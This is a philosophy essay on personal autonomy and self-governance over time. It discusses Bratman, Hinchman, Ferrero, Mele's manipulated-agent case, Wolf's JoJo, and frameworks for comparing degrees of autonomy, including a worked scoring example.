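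Nefsky and Tenenbaum have an example that suits Holton's account. A woman has promised her aunt a quilt by the day after tomorrow, and expects her cousin to invite her to a karaoke bar tomorrow evening. When the call comes, she chants "quilt for auntie!" to herself to avoid thinking about the invitation. She suspects that if she weighed up the options now, she would find a way to justify going. Like Ulysses, she is keeping part of her own mind from affecting what she does, but she goes on sewing because she still intends to, whereas he stays on board because of the ropes.

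Nefsky and Tenenbaum point out that the same thing can happen without any earlier decision. A man who has dived into a cold pool after his wedding ring may chant "must get the ring" to stop himself from considering whether to give up. They conclude that temptation raises no special problem about acting on past decisions.

This strategy works only while the person doesn't reconsider. Holton doesn't recommend acting against one's current judgement. According to Nefsky and Tenenbaum, he thinks a person should avoid reconsidering because she would then abandon her resolution, and acting on it would no longer be rational. So he can explain the quilter but not the woman at the party, who has already changed her mind. Bratman agrees that refusing to reconsider is often sensible, but he thinks people often do reconsider and still resist temptation.

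Chrisoula Andreou raises a difficulty for both of them. As Ferrero reports it, if we think of a person as a series of momentary agents, it is unclear why the present agent should defer to the values of an earlier one, or to a standpoint that covers them all. Bratman has an answer for someone who cares now about governing herself over time, since she isn't deferring to anyone else's values when she sticks to her plan, but he has much less to say to someone who doesn't care about it.

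### Trusting the person who decided

If following through on an intention can itself be a reason to follow through, it may count as a reason even when it shouldn't. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire with a reliable intention detector offers a man a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make him ill for a day or two. He gets the money in the morning if he had the intention at midnight, whether or not he then drinks the toxin.

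Suppose he somehow forms the intention and is paid. At noon he has nothing to gain by drinking. If drinking scores −2 and not drinking scores 0, an end worth 3 would raise drinking to 1, and he would have to make himself ill to govern himself. Bratman thinks this is clearly wrong. He doesn't want to say that the end just happens to weigh less in this case, since it could outweigh the wine. He answers that a plan often covers a later time at which the agent will look back on what she did. The woman will be glad tomorrow that she stopped at one glass, but the man will regret having drunk the toxin, so by drinking it he would not be acting together with his later self.

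Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, doubts that regret works in quite this way, and tests an earlier version of Bratman's idea. Suppose the man is due to give an important lecture that afternoon, and reconsidering the toxin would disrupt his preparation so badly that he would rather be ill. He then expects not to regret drinking it without further thought, and to regret reopening the question, so he passes Bratman's test. Hinchman once thought that this man could form the intention to drink, but now thinks he can't, because the man's lack of regret would have nothing to do with any reason to drink, and he would still lack a decision he could reasonably trust.

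On this view, someone who follows through on an intention trusts the self that formed it. Hinchman (2014) describes how forming an intention can make it rational for her to follow through even if she would abandon it on reconsidering. The trust need not be blind, because she examined her reasons when she made the decision. In his later work, Hinchman takes the relevant regret to be regret at having trusted oneself, so a bad outcome alone isn't enough.

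Hinchman also denies that we should simply predict what the agent will regret. In one of his examples, someone is about to join a cult that will make her hate her parents, and she plans to spend a loving week with them first. She expects to regret that week for the rest of her life, but this doesn't stop her from making the plan or give her a reason to drop it. Hinchman concludes that the later perspective that matters is the one she projects from how she now makes sense of the plan, even if she never occupies it. The regret must also be fair, unlike that of an embittered old man who condemns nearly everything he did when he was young, including things that made good sense at the time.

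Anyone using later regret as evidence should therefore find out what caused it. If the woman at the party wakes up wishing she had stopped at one drink, her regret is some evidence of how well she governed herself. It is much weaker evidence if she joins a temperance movement ten years later and then regrets every glass she ever drank.

An example from Hinchman also shows that a judge can't infer self-governance from the fact that someone sticks to his plans despite fear and inconvenience. An unwilling addict plans to buy drugs, but on his dealer's front step he is tempted to run away because the dealer frightens him. Running away out of fear would be weak-willed relative to his plan, although the plan is itself weak-willed relative to his resolution to give up drugs. Hinchman uses this to argue that an intention can be rationally stable even when the action isn't fully the agent's own. The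 example doesn't refute Bratman's account of self-governance over time, which requires the addict to govern himself on the doorstep as well as to have a persisting plan.

### Is there anything to explain?

Nefsky and Tenenbaum deny that acting on an earlier decision needs a special explanation, although the discussion so far has suggested that it does. They describe and reject the worry that the woman at the taco shop is taking orders from her earlier self.

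Several philosophers have tried to answer the worry by showing that a decision puts some rational pressure on the person later. David Velleman argues that a decision must give her a reason to follow through, since otherwise she could control her future conduct only by treating her later self as a passive instrument. Sarah Paul argues that someone who breaks her decisions gets evidence that they don't determine what she does, and so finds it harder to rely on them when it matters. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that the woman would then be eating her burrito partly to protect her ability to make decisions, even though she chose it because it would be delicious.

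They also doubt that control is innocent just because it works through rational pressure. Suppose you plan to clean your house thoroughly today, and a neighbour scatters his dirty laundry on your floor and blocks the doors so that you can't get rid of it. You must now either give up your plan or wash his clothes. He has manipulated you, even though he worked entirely through your own commitment to taking the necessary means to your ends.

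Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & Division of Deliberative Labor*, avoids this objection. He denies that a decision about the future triggers the later action without the agent's rational involvement. On his view, people decide in advance because they can't deliberate equally well at all times. The decision gives them a reason not to deliberate again, provided that conditions for deliberating haven't improved and they could expect to reach the same conclusion. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that a decision about lunch usually meets neither condition. At noon the woman knows better than she did at breakfast what she feels like eating, and she may well change her mind if she thinks about it. Yet she seems perfectly autonomous if she just walks to the shop and orders without reconsidering. Nor would there be anything wrong with her reconsidering on the way, when she might otherwise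 be doing nothing important.

Their own explanation is that the woman decided to get the burrito and then got it. She can seem to be controlled by somebody else only if we treat the person at breakfast as a different agent. But then we can't say that the person at breakfast was deciding what she herself would do later, which is the kind of decision the puzzle was supposed to be about.

This is convincing in the lunch case, so a judge needn't look for a special reason behind every planned action. But it doesn't help the woman at the party. Nefsky and Tenenbaum say that someone who has changed her overall view and acts on her old one is at best weak-willed. The woman knows that she is the same person who made the resolution this morning, but she can't tell from that whether to act on this morning's evaluation or tonight's.

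### Sharing one standpoint

Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, explains why "it was me" may not settle whether an agent governs herself over time. Someone can remain the same person in the ordinary sense while her outlook changes completely, and she can accept or reject a standpoint only in the present. Ferrero uses "temporal self" for the short, moving stretch of time in which a person can directly think and act. In each new stretch, she may not recognise her earlier standpoint as her own.

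There are two ways she might still carry on with something she began. In the first, her selves at different times cooperate like neighbours who repair a shared fence, each for reasons of their own. In the second, they share a single standpoint that covers the whole period. She then treats burdens now and benefits later as belonging to one life, and tries to keep her pursuits consistent over time. Ferrero thinks only the second way makes her a fully integrated agent. She can't argue herself into accepting the standpoint on the grounds that she is already such an agent, because accepting it is part of what makes her one.

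Ferrero says that this self-recruitment normally happens by default and without reflection, and that we notice it mainly in a crisis or when thinking about the distant future. He imagines someone who lives from day to day in stable surroundings and is suddenly asked to plan for retirement. She may see the old woman who will draw the pension as herself, or as someone she would be doing a favour. Even if she sees it as a favour, she might pay in every month for thirty years, and her bank records would look like those of someone who shares a standpoint with her older self. Anyone judging whether she governs herself over time would therefore have to ask her why she is saving.

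Bratman uses shared agency as a metaphor for a single agent, though the comparison may seem to fit the neighbours better. On his view, the end of governing herself over time gives the agent a reason, within her present standpoint, to keep that standpoint connected with her standpoints at other times. In practice this brings him close to Ferrero. They differ more over what has to be explained first, since Ferrero begins with the possibility that a person will become divided from herself over time, while Bratman begins with the plans that connect her actions.

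### Lives in segments

All these views treat connection over time as an achievement, at least for someone who wants to govern herself over that time. Millgram thinks human lives are properly segmented. People specialise, and when one way of life stops working they do well to move on to another, with different aims and different standards for what counts as a reason. A soldier who becomes a nurse at forty may need to pay close attention to pain she used to discount, and she would be a bad nurse if she kept all her old policies.

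Bratman's model doesn't require an agent to live by one set of policies from youth to old age, though this would be a serious objection to any theory that made such a life the ideal. The plan an agent is carrying out determines the period that matters, and other ends can outweigh the end of governing oneself over time. Bratman also accepts Sartre's thought that a project may collapse "into the past in the light of a new project". So the soldier can govern herself over her twenty years in the army and then over her years on the ward, without any plan that covers both.

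Ferrero also allows for this, since he thinks that a period of integration may be much shorter than a life and that nothing in the idea of integration shows the longest period to be the best. But he warns that lives don't always divide neatly. He adapts Derek Parfit's example of a young socialist Russian nobleman who expects to lose his ideals as he grows older. If the change is sudden, we can treat the young man and the old one as having separate standpoints. But if he changes gradually over decades, the middle-aged man may share some projects with each of them, even though they share none with each other. In that case, a judge can't simply split the life in two and assess each half.

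A more general plan that covers the whole life sometimes explains a change of career. The soldier who became a nurse, for instance, might have wanted to be useful in both careers. But almost any two careers would fit under such a plan, and it may have determined very little of what she did in either. Ferrero similarly warns that ever more general forms of unity could leave us with an empty self.

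Segmentation is a bigger problem for the argument that policies have authority because they help to make someone one person over time. If the soldier's policies unified only her years in the army, it is hard to see why they should have authority over what she does on the ward. Bratman could accept this and say that policies have authority only over the period they organise. He would then have to explain what gives her the authority to end one period and begin another, since neither set of policies covers the change.

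Sometimes an ordinary plan covers the change. She may have decided at thirty-five to leave the army when her term ended, and spent her evenings studying for the nursing entrance exam. In that case a plan she made as a soldier governed the change, even if she couldn't yet know what she would care about as a nurse. But if she woke one morning and found that the army no longer meant anything to her, no decision of hers governed the change, however well she has run her life since.

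## Where did its policies come from, and do they answer to reasons?

The soldier who woke one morning and no longer cared about the army didn't decide to change. Suppose her sister, who had always hated her enlisting, paid someone to alter her mind in the night, and the soldier woke with a set of policies suited to nursing. On the ward, these policies guide her deliberation, agree with one another and connect what she does from one week to the next. Most people would still hesitate to say that she governs herself, and an account that considers only how her attitudes fit together can't explain why. Such an account also gives no grounds for objecting to policies that are coherent but vicious or absurd.

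### Ann and Beth

The best-known case of this kind comes from Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. He has psychologists work out which values make Ann work so hard, and brainwashers then give Beth those values and remove any competing ones. Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much. When she reflects on her new life, she approves of it, just as Ann does of hers.

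The argument from the case has three premises.

1. Ann and Beth now have the same relevant attitudes and abilities.
2. If autonomy depended only on an agent's present attitudes and abilities, they would be equally autonomous.
3. Ann has her values autonomously and Beth doesn't.

The case therefore implies that the right present structure is not *sufficient* for self-governance, though it may still be necessary. The vulnerable premise in Bratman's argument from personal identity is that an agent endorses whatever a policy endorses if the policy organises her life, it concerns what counts as a reason, and she is satisfied with it.

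Bratman can question the first premise, at least at first. On his account, self-governance over time requires links between what an agent decides and what she does later, and on the first morning nothing Beth decided before is linked in this way to her new policies. But once she has made and carried out plans under them for ten years, Bratman will find it hard to distinguish her from Ann. The third premise may also be less obvious by then.

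Philosophers disagree about why manipulated people seem unfree. According to Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, incompatibilists, who think nobody acts freely if prior causes determine everything she does, say we notice that the victim lacks ultimate control. Many of their opponents say we are responding to damage to her psychological capacities. Garnett's *Freedom and Indoctrination* attributes the problem to a loss of what he calls social autonomy. We can imagine that a lightning strike, rather than the dean, gave Beth her new values. If she then seems no less autonomous than someone whose outlook changed after an illness, our original worry was probably that another person had imposed his will on her.

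### Conditions on the past

John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire's history determines whether a person is autonomous with respect to it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which are roughly these:

- She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
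- Her self-reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Beth fails the first condition because she would have fought the dean if she had known what he was doing. A woman who slowly comes to love philosophy at university, and is happy when she notices this, can meet all three.

Mele's own theory covers when an agent is compelled to have a value, and so doesn't have it autonomously. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, describes its two main conditions. First, the agent acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her principles. Second, as a result, she is practically unable to shed it, meaning that her own psychology prevents her from creating the conditions in which she could give it up, and those conditions won't arise in some other way.

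There are two exceptions. The bypassing doesn't count if the agent arranged it, as when a smoker pays a hypnotist to make him loathe cigarettes. An agent also isn't compelled if she has, or used to have, other attitudes that would support her identifying with the value, unless those attitudes themselves came from unwanted bypassing that she can't undo. Neither exception applies to Beth, whose old values opposed the new ones.

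Both parts of the condition must be met. If Beth could give up her new values by taking a month's holiday, Mele's theory would give us no grounds for calling her compelled, however badly the dean had behaved.

Christman later revised his theory. As Weimer reports it, the new test is whether the agent would feel alienated from an attitude if she reflected on it critically and in light of how she came to have it. One advantage is that someone could run this test by telling Beth about the dean and watching what she does. But she might well approve of what the dean did because, as Weimer points out, her answer will depend on her present attitudes, which the brainwashers gave her.

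### Keeping an attitude and being able to revise it

A good history isn't enough to make a desire autonomous either. Mele imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who, after careful reflection, makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. Later she learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and judges that she should get rid of her desire for heroin, but she can't. Although she developed the desire autonomously, she no longer has it autonomously.

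In 1993 Mele concluded from this case that an agent has a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or doesn't rationally judge that shedding it would be best. Weimer notes that Mele's later theory omits this condition and so can't explain why Alice doesn't have her desire autonomously, since nothing bypassed her capacities when she acquired it.

Requiring that people be able to shed all their values would be too strict. When Martin Luther reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other", his inability to abandon his beliefs was hardly evidence that they weren't his own. Mele's 1993 condition allows for this, because Luther didn't think he should abandon them. But Weimer thinks the condition is too weak. He describes a second experimental addict who meets it because she has great willpower and access to a good clinic, and could give up heroin if she ever judged that she should. Yet she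 is as stuck as Alice, because the drug keeps her from forming that judgement. She thinks only about the next dose, and if she tried to assess the experiment, she would conclude that she had everything under control.

Richard Arneson's proposal covers this case better. He requires an autonomous agent to remain disposed to review her plan of life if disturbing evidence turns up, though she may decide how much evidence should prompt a review. Weimer applies the idea to single attitudes and doesn't let the agent set that threshold. He wants her to be able to recognise when new circumstances call an attitude into question, review it rationally, and change it if she judges that she should.

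Weimer tests this by imagining that, on the evening before Luther's hearing, someone had shown him reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages on which his views rested. If Luther's commitment had made him unable to take in this evidence, we would begin to doubt that he controlled that commitment. In fact, Luther reportedly said that he would retract if Scripture or clear reason convinced him. So a person can be immovable while nothing relevant changes and still hold her values autonomously.

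### Replies from those who look only at structure

Weimer reads Frankfurt as denying that we need to distinguish between such twins, so Frankfurt seems to reject the third premise about Ann and Beth. This is consistent, but it implies that the dean had no lasting effect on Beth's autonomy once the treatment was over.

David Shoemaker instead looks for a difference in the agent as she is now. He suggests that implanted attitudes aren't the agent's own because she can't reflect on them critically. That would be true of clumsy brainwashing, but Weimer answers that the manipulator can leave the victim's ability to reflect alone and make the new values so central that she judges everything else by them. Beth can reflect as well as Ann can, but her reflection starts from valuing philosophy.

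Bratman replied while discussing moral responsibility, and Fischer and Ravizza (2000) quote his reply in *Replies*. He thinks such cases show only that a match between an agent's higher and lower desires at a single moment isn't enough for responsibility. He then supposes that a neurosurgeon operates on him without his knowledge or consent and gives him a hierarchy of desires whose continued presence is strongly responsive to reasons. The surgeon deserves criticism, but in Bratman's view she may still have produced a responsible agent. Here he is asking for more than coherence. If Beth's new devotion to philosophy would fade when it began to ruin her health or her friendships, it is easier to accept that the devotion is hers, whoever started it.

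Fischer and Ravizza, who think responsibility depends on history, also rely on cases of drunkenness. Two drivers are equally out of control, but one chose to drink and the other didn't know someone had spiked his lemonade. Only the first is responsible for his crash. Bratman objects that such cases show only that history matters when an agent's present condition isn't sufficient for responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza concede that the cases aren't decisive, but ask why history should matter only then.

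The drunkenness cases support a historical view of responsibility more than a historical view of self-governance. The first driver's choice to drink makes him responsible for swerving into a wall, but it doesn't mean he governed the swerve.

### Nobody chooses their first values

The historical view also has a difficulty, because Ann didn't choose her first values either. Her parents may have praised her for finishing her homework long before she could ask whether diligence was worth having. The same is true of anyone who copies policies in childhood, as Millgram says we all do, and of artificial systems whose dispositions come from training. *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that nobody would be autonomous if autonomy required people to create their values from nothing. Hyun, in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, requires authentic values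 to have a history free of coercion, manipulation and constraint, but few childhoods would meet this condition if we applied it strictly.

Mele's condition seems to permit ordinary upbringing, since a two-year-old has hardly any capacities for control that her parents could bypass. But it may permit too much. Parents who gave a toddler an unshakeable devotion to philosophy would bypass almost nothing, while the dean bypassed a great deal, yet the toddler might grow up with the same outlook as the woman whose capacities the dean bypassed.

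A defender can add that an upbringing must not stop the child from developing the capacity to question what she has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the intuition behind this, that someone whose education took away that capacity would be governed by her "programmers". We can then check much of what matters about a childhood by looking at whether the adult has this capacity.

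### JoJo

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (Wolf 1987), Susan Wolf also accepts that people can't create themselves, and asks what else an agent needs. Her example is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up at his father's side, admires him and comes to share his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he says yes without hesitation.

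Wolf doubts that JoJo is responsible for what he does. He acts on desires that his deepest values support, so he meets the conditions in Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts. But Wolf thinks he lacks sanity, which she defines as the ability to tell right from wrong and to see the world for what it is. She partly extends this judgment to some slaveholders and Nazis whose societies left them unable to know better.

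Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, found that their students resisted this conclusion, mostly because they couldn't believe JoJo would fail to see that torture is wrong. They then ran a survey at Bowling Green State University, in which students rated how blameworthy a dictator was from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average was 5.8 when the story left out the dictator's upbringing, and 4.77 for a version very close to Wolf's, which added that the country was entirely cut off from the outside world. So JoJo's childhood reduced the blame, but the students still thought him more than somewhat blameworthy.

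These ratings measure blame, and JoJo might deserve less blame but still govern himself. It sounds more natural to say that he runs his life by terrible values than to say that he doesn't run it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument on the other side. If someone is committed to doing only what he has good reason to do, but does something else because he is wrong about his reasons, then in a sense he hasn't authorised what he is doing. This applies to JoJo if, as Faraci and Shoemaker describe him, he thinks his cruelty is morally required. But it applies equally to a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug because of a misprint in her textbook, and nobody would say that she has stopped governing herself. She would change the prescription if a colleague showed her the error, whereas JoJo meets every objection with puzzled disdain. His inability to correct the mistake therefore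 seems to count against his self-government more than the mistake itself does.

### How much responsiveness, and to which reasons?

Almost everyone responds to some reason. Mele imagines Fred, whose fear of leaving his house has kept him indoors for ten years, even on the day of his daughter's wedding. He would have gone out if the house had caught fire, because fire frightens him even more. Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying in, although they wouldn't blame him, and they distinguish him from someone with a truly irresistible urge. Self-governance seems to require more than responding to some reason, because if only a greater fear can overcome Fred's fear, his reasons for being at the wedding have no influence on it.

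Philosophers also disagree about which reasons count. In *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, Knutzen (2020) treats autonomy as mainly the capacity to recognise what genuinely matters and act on it, with having attitudes of one's own as secondary. Less demanding accounts require only that the agent can draw conclusions from what she already believes and wants, and adjust her motives to fit. JoJo might do well by this standard but badly by Knutzen's.

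Content-neutral accounts put no limits on what an autonomous person may value. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require only that she accept her values on her own, free from influences such as manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. Substantive accounts also restrict the values themselves, or require that she be able to bring them into line with reasonable ones.

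Much of this dispute concerns an example of Thomas Hill's, which Knutzen quotes. A wife is happy and proud to devote herself to her husband. She wears the clothes he likes, invites the guests he wants and hardly forms any interests of her own. On a content-neutral view, she can be autonomous if she freely chose this life. Others think her subservience itself makes her less autonomous. Wilson (2020), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect*, makes self-respect a condition of autonomy, so a choice is less autonomous the more a failure of self-respect motivates it. This would let a judge distinguish the wife's wish to please a man she loves from a belief that her own plans don't matter.

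Content-neutral accounts are less neutral than they look, because anyone who applies them has to decide which social conditioning is unacceptable. It is hard to decide this without a view about what a decent upbringing should leave a person able to recognize.

Critics usually worry that substantive accounts deny autonomy to people whose values are merely unusual. A nun, for example, has given up property, marriage and most of the say over where she lives. A judge who sees no value in religious obedience might conclude that she cannot recognize good reasons and feel entitled to overrule her. Knutzen takes seriously the charge that such accounts are illiberal, but argues that, properly understood, they needn't be. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* distinguishes between different uses of the idea of autonomy. A standard meant to guide an individual's own thought and action need not also set the limits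 of state power or the test for legal competence, so the nun could fall short of the ideal without anyone gaining a right to interfere.

It also helps to look at the nun's capacity to respond to reasons before looking at her conclusions. The judge could start with considerations that matter by her own standards, such as evidence that her superior has been stealing from the poor. If she can take this in and say what would make her leave, her staying doesn't show that she is blind to reasons. This test is less risky than asking whether she agrees with the judge about how to live. But it won't expose everything that is wrong with JoJo, since his own standards may give him no reason to reconsider.

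### When nobody knows the history

A judge often has no record of how someone came by her policies, but can still look for clues in the present. A sudden change that suits somebody else and that she can't explain is a reason to look further, though people also fall in love or lose their faith suddenly. The judge can also give her new evidence that bears on her policies, to find out whether she is able to question them.

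No amount of this will distinguish Beth from Ann, because Mele designed the two to be indistinguishable in this way. How much that should worry a judge depends on the setting. Secret brainwashing is rare, but controlling partners and closed religious communities aren't. If the person being judged has lived with either, the judge should be slower to assume that her history was ordinary.

Otherwise the judge can say that the woman governs herself by these policies now and can revise them, but that nobody knows whether she came to them freely. Frankfurt would think this addition makes no difference. For Mele, how she came to her policies could overturn the verdict, so the judge should say what discovery would overturn it. If an invoice showed that the dean had hired brainwashers, a judge who had called Beth autonomous would have to reconsider whether her values were her own. The judge's observations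 about how she plans her days and keeps to those plans would still be true.

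## How degrees of autonomy are compared

Few people would get a clear answer to all six questions asked so far. A man may plan well and keep to his policies at work, but drink more than he means to, and have changed his mind last year about something he had told everyone was final. A yes-or-no verdict on whether he governs himself seems silly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports that some philosophers, including Catriona Mackenzie and Suzy Killmister, think of autonomy as having separable dimensions. We can then ask in which respects this man governs himself, and whether he does so more than his brother, who never drinks but also never plans.

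### What can vary

Reach is how much of an agent's conduct her policies cover. A woman with policies about money, work and her friendships has more reach than a man whose only policy is to pay his debts. But policies on questions that never come up shouldn't count. Benjamin Kiesewetter objects that on Bratman's view we would have a reason to take a position on every possible action. Brunero, who also criticizes Bratman, answers that the reason covers only questions likely to bear on what we do. He has no reason, for example, to decide on the best autumn route from Bangor to Caribou if he isn't going to drive in northern Maine. He adds that taking more positions need not make someone more self-governing, since self-governance also requires other things.

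Coherence is how well an agent's plans and policies fit together. A conflict that comes up every week matters more than one between policies that rarely apply at the same time.

Effectiveness is how strong a contrary desire an agent's policies can withstand, which differs from whether she succeeds in carrying them out. Suppose a woman's policy is to visit her mother every Sunday, but floods close the road for a month. She hasn't visited, but none of her own desires defeated her policy. Weimer criticises Mele for equating autonomous action with effective action, and requires only that an agent be able to use adequate self-control in deciding whether and how to act on her attitudes.

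Endurance is how long an agent keeps her policies. A judge has to leave out attitudes that the agent is merely stuck with. Otherwise Alice, the specialist who made herself a heroin addict and then couldn't stop, would do better on endurance with every year of addiction. Weimer takes from Richard Arneson a distinction between two ways of measuring autonomy. On the first, an attitude that someone formed autonomously stays autonomous for as long as she has it. On the second, she must also maintain it autonomously. Alice's case is a good reason to use the second.

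An agent can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. For thirty years, a man may sincerely intend to stop lying to his wife and have no conflicting policy, yet lie to her most weeks.

Bratman's remarks on degree mainly concern connections over time. For example, a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law loses some self-governance only if she could have stayed with criminal law and still governed herself. Suppose two students make this switch, one on a whim and the other because her university has closed its criminal law programme. Their transcripts look alike, but only the student who switched on a whim has governed herself less than she could have.

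Bratman therefore compares what an agent did with what she might have done. He doesn't explain how to compare her with someone else, or how much a given break reduces her autonomy. The reduction plausibly depends on how much she had built on the abandoned plan. If she switches in the first week of term, few connections break, but if she switches a month before her final exams, she throws away a good deal of planned work.

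### One action, one area, a whole life

We can ask how autonomous a person is in a single action, in one area of her life, or in her life as a whole, and the answers may differ. A teacher who raises one essay's mark out of fondness for the student doesn't govern that action, though she may govern her marking very well in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites addicted smokers, who are autonomous in a general sense even if some of them can't control their smoking.

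Weimer observes that if we start with particular areas, the autonomy of a whole life will be some function of the autonomy of its parts, but he doesn't say which function. An average is often misleading, because failure in one area can spread to others. A smoker and a compulsive gambler may each start with only one area they can't govern. The smoker spends too much on cigarettes and stands outside in the rain, but he can still choose his work and keep his promises. The gambler loses the rent, lies to his friends about it and leaves work early to get to the betting shop. Before combining the areas of a life, a judge needs to know how much else depends on each of them.

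### Thresholds and scales

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy from ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. Any plausible account of it has to include most adults, because people connect it with legal responsibility, equal political standing and protection from paternalism. Ideal autonomy is a goal that very few people, if any, reach.

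Basic autonomy works as a threshold. A patient above it has the right to refuse an operation, and a patient who runs her life much better has no greater right. If a woman governs herself less well than her sister, that is no reason to let the sister decide for her. A scale is useful for other purposes, such as judging whether someone governs herself better than she did last year, or which of her failings to work on first.

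A threshold and a scale may also measure different things. Joel Feinberg distinguished the capacity to govern oneself from the actual condition of doing so. Legal tests usually concern the capacity. A husband who could decide where to live, but always leaves it to his wife, would pass such a test but score low on any scale of how far he governs that part of his life. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the capacity for critical reflection can itself be more or less developed, so two people who pass may still differ in that capacity.

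### Killmister's four dimensions

Killmister's *Taking the Measure of Autonomy* (2018) is probably the fullest attempt to measure autonomy. Killmister wants to find out both how autonomous an agent is and what shape the agent's autonomy has. In her theory, people take on commitments by valuing, believing and intending things, and they govern themselves by upholding those commitments. Mitchell-Yellin's review of the book explains the theory's four dimensions.

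- Self-definition concerns the agent's beliefs, values and goals. The more coherent they are, the more autonomous she is on this dimension. A man who values frugality and also aims to own a racehorse does badly here.
- Self-realisation concerns deliberating, intending and acting. The agent falls short if she intends what she recognises as the worse option, or if she doesn't do what she intends.
- Self-unification concerns the fit between the other two. It asks whether her intentions and actions uphold the commitments that come from her beliefs, values and goals, and whether she changes these in the ways she intends to.
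- Self-constitution concerns how far she takes on commitments at all, as opposed to how well she upholds them.

Self-definition, self-realisation and self-unification measure what Killmister calls local autonomy. Self-constitution measures global autonomy and supplies a threshold. To reach it, an agent must have some beliefs, values or goals, be willing and able to deliberate seriously and to act, and be able to align her attitudes and actions with each other. The threshold isn't all or nothing, since she can meet one of these requirements and miss another. Severe pain, for instance, can make someone unwilling to deliberate, temporarily lowering her global autonomy.

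This theory includes reach, because an agent is more self-constituting when its beliefs, values and goals are wider in scope. Endurance is not a separate dimension, but it presumably matters because most people are committed to not abandoning their beliefs, values or goals without good reason.

Suppose a woman sets out to visit her mother but drives to the wrong hospital because she is mistaken about the address. Killmister counts her failure to do as she intended against her self-realisation, but Weimer would not think her any less autonomous. Weimer's view seems better for comparing people, since otherwise the luckier of two equally resolute people would count as governing herself more. But someone whose intentions never came to anything would be missing something important, and we might want a measure that shows it.

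The theory is most useful for people like Thomas Hill's deferential wife, who happily organises her life around her husband's wishes. Her values, intentions and actions agree, so her local autonomy is high, but her global autonomy is low. Killmister points out that she is in a double bind, because developing interests of her own will conflict with her deference and reduce her local autonomy, while avoiding that conflict will keep her global autonomy low. A single total would not show this, and might even fall while she was beginning to run her own life.

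Mitchell-Yellin is less convinced by Killmister's treatment of an agent who could abandon any attitude at will. He extends the case to someone who has abandoned every commitment and goes along with whatever happens. On Killmister's view, this person doesn't damage her autonomy on the local dimensions, because she has no commitments that could conflict, but she is not autonomous overall because her self-constitution is so low. Mitchell-Yellin replies that local autonomy should require actual coherence, not just the absence of conflict. This seems right. If someone has hardly any policies, a judge would do better to leave her coherence unscored than to give her full marks for it.

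Killmister also accepts that a thoroughly manipulated agent can count as autonomous. She rejects a condition on how people acquire their attitudes because it would rule out much of early childhood education. To avoid counting such agents as autonomous, Mitchell-Yellin suggests that valuing something may partly consist in responding to it emotionally over time, in line with one's judgements about its worth. On this view, Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed overnight, didn't yet value philosophy on the first morning, however much she wanted to get to her desk. But after a few years of such responses she would value it, and the same problem would arise.

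### Comparing three people

Suppose a judge scores three people from 0 to 5 on reach, coherence, effectiveness and endurance. A has policies about most areas of her life. They mostly agree with one another, and she mostly follows them despite ordinary temptations, but she tends to replace them after a couple of years. B is similar, but his policies cover less, conflict more and change sooner. C has policies only about honesty and his family. They fit together well and he has held them since he was young, but he gives in to temptation most of the time.

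| | Reach | Coherence | Effectiveness | Endurance | Total, equal weights | Total, coherence and endurance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 17 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 19 |

The judge can say that A governs herself more than B without deciding how much each of the four dimensions matters, because A matches B on effectiveness and scores higher on the other three. B could rank higher only if a high score on some dimension counted against A.

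A and C are harder to compare because their order depends on the weights. With equal weights, A is ahead by 12 to 11, but if coherence and endurance count double, C is ahead by 19 to 17. If coherence and endurance each have weight *w* and the others have weight 1, A's total is 7 + 5*w* and C's is 3 + 8*w*. These are equal when *w* is 4/3, so C is ahead when *w* is any higher.

I would be reluctant to put C ahead on the grounds that his policies have lasted longer. Someone might defend the extra weight by appealing to Bratman's claim that policies have authority because they help to hold a life together, but it is hard to see how policies that C usually breaks could hold much of his life together. Someone who cared mainly about whether C knows where he stands might reasonably disagree.

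Adding the scores is also a choice, and it allows a high score on one measure to make up for a zero on another. An agent whose policies had no effect on what it did could still reach 15. Multiplying the scores avoids this, because a single zero makes the result zero. A then gets 72, C gets 32 and B gets 18. This may be too harsh on B, whose result is a quarter of A's even though B is only one point behind her on each of three measures.

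The scores are also more precise than the judge's knowledge. He may be confident that C's policies have lasted longer than A's without knowing whether the difference deserves two points or four. If he had used a longer scale and given C a 6 for endurance, leaving all other scores alone, nobody's rank on any measure would have changed, but with equal weights C would now be ahead of A by 13 to 12. The result of comparing A and B would not change under any rescaling that keeps the ranks on each measure the same.

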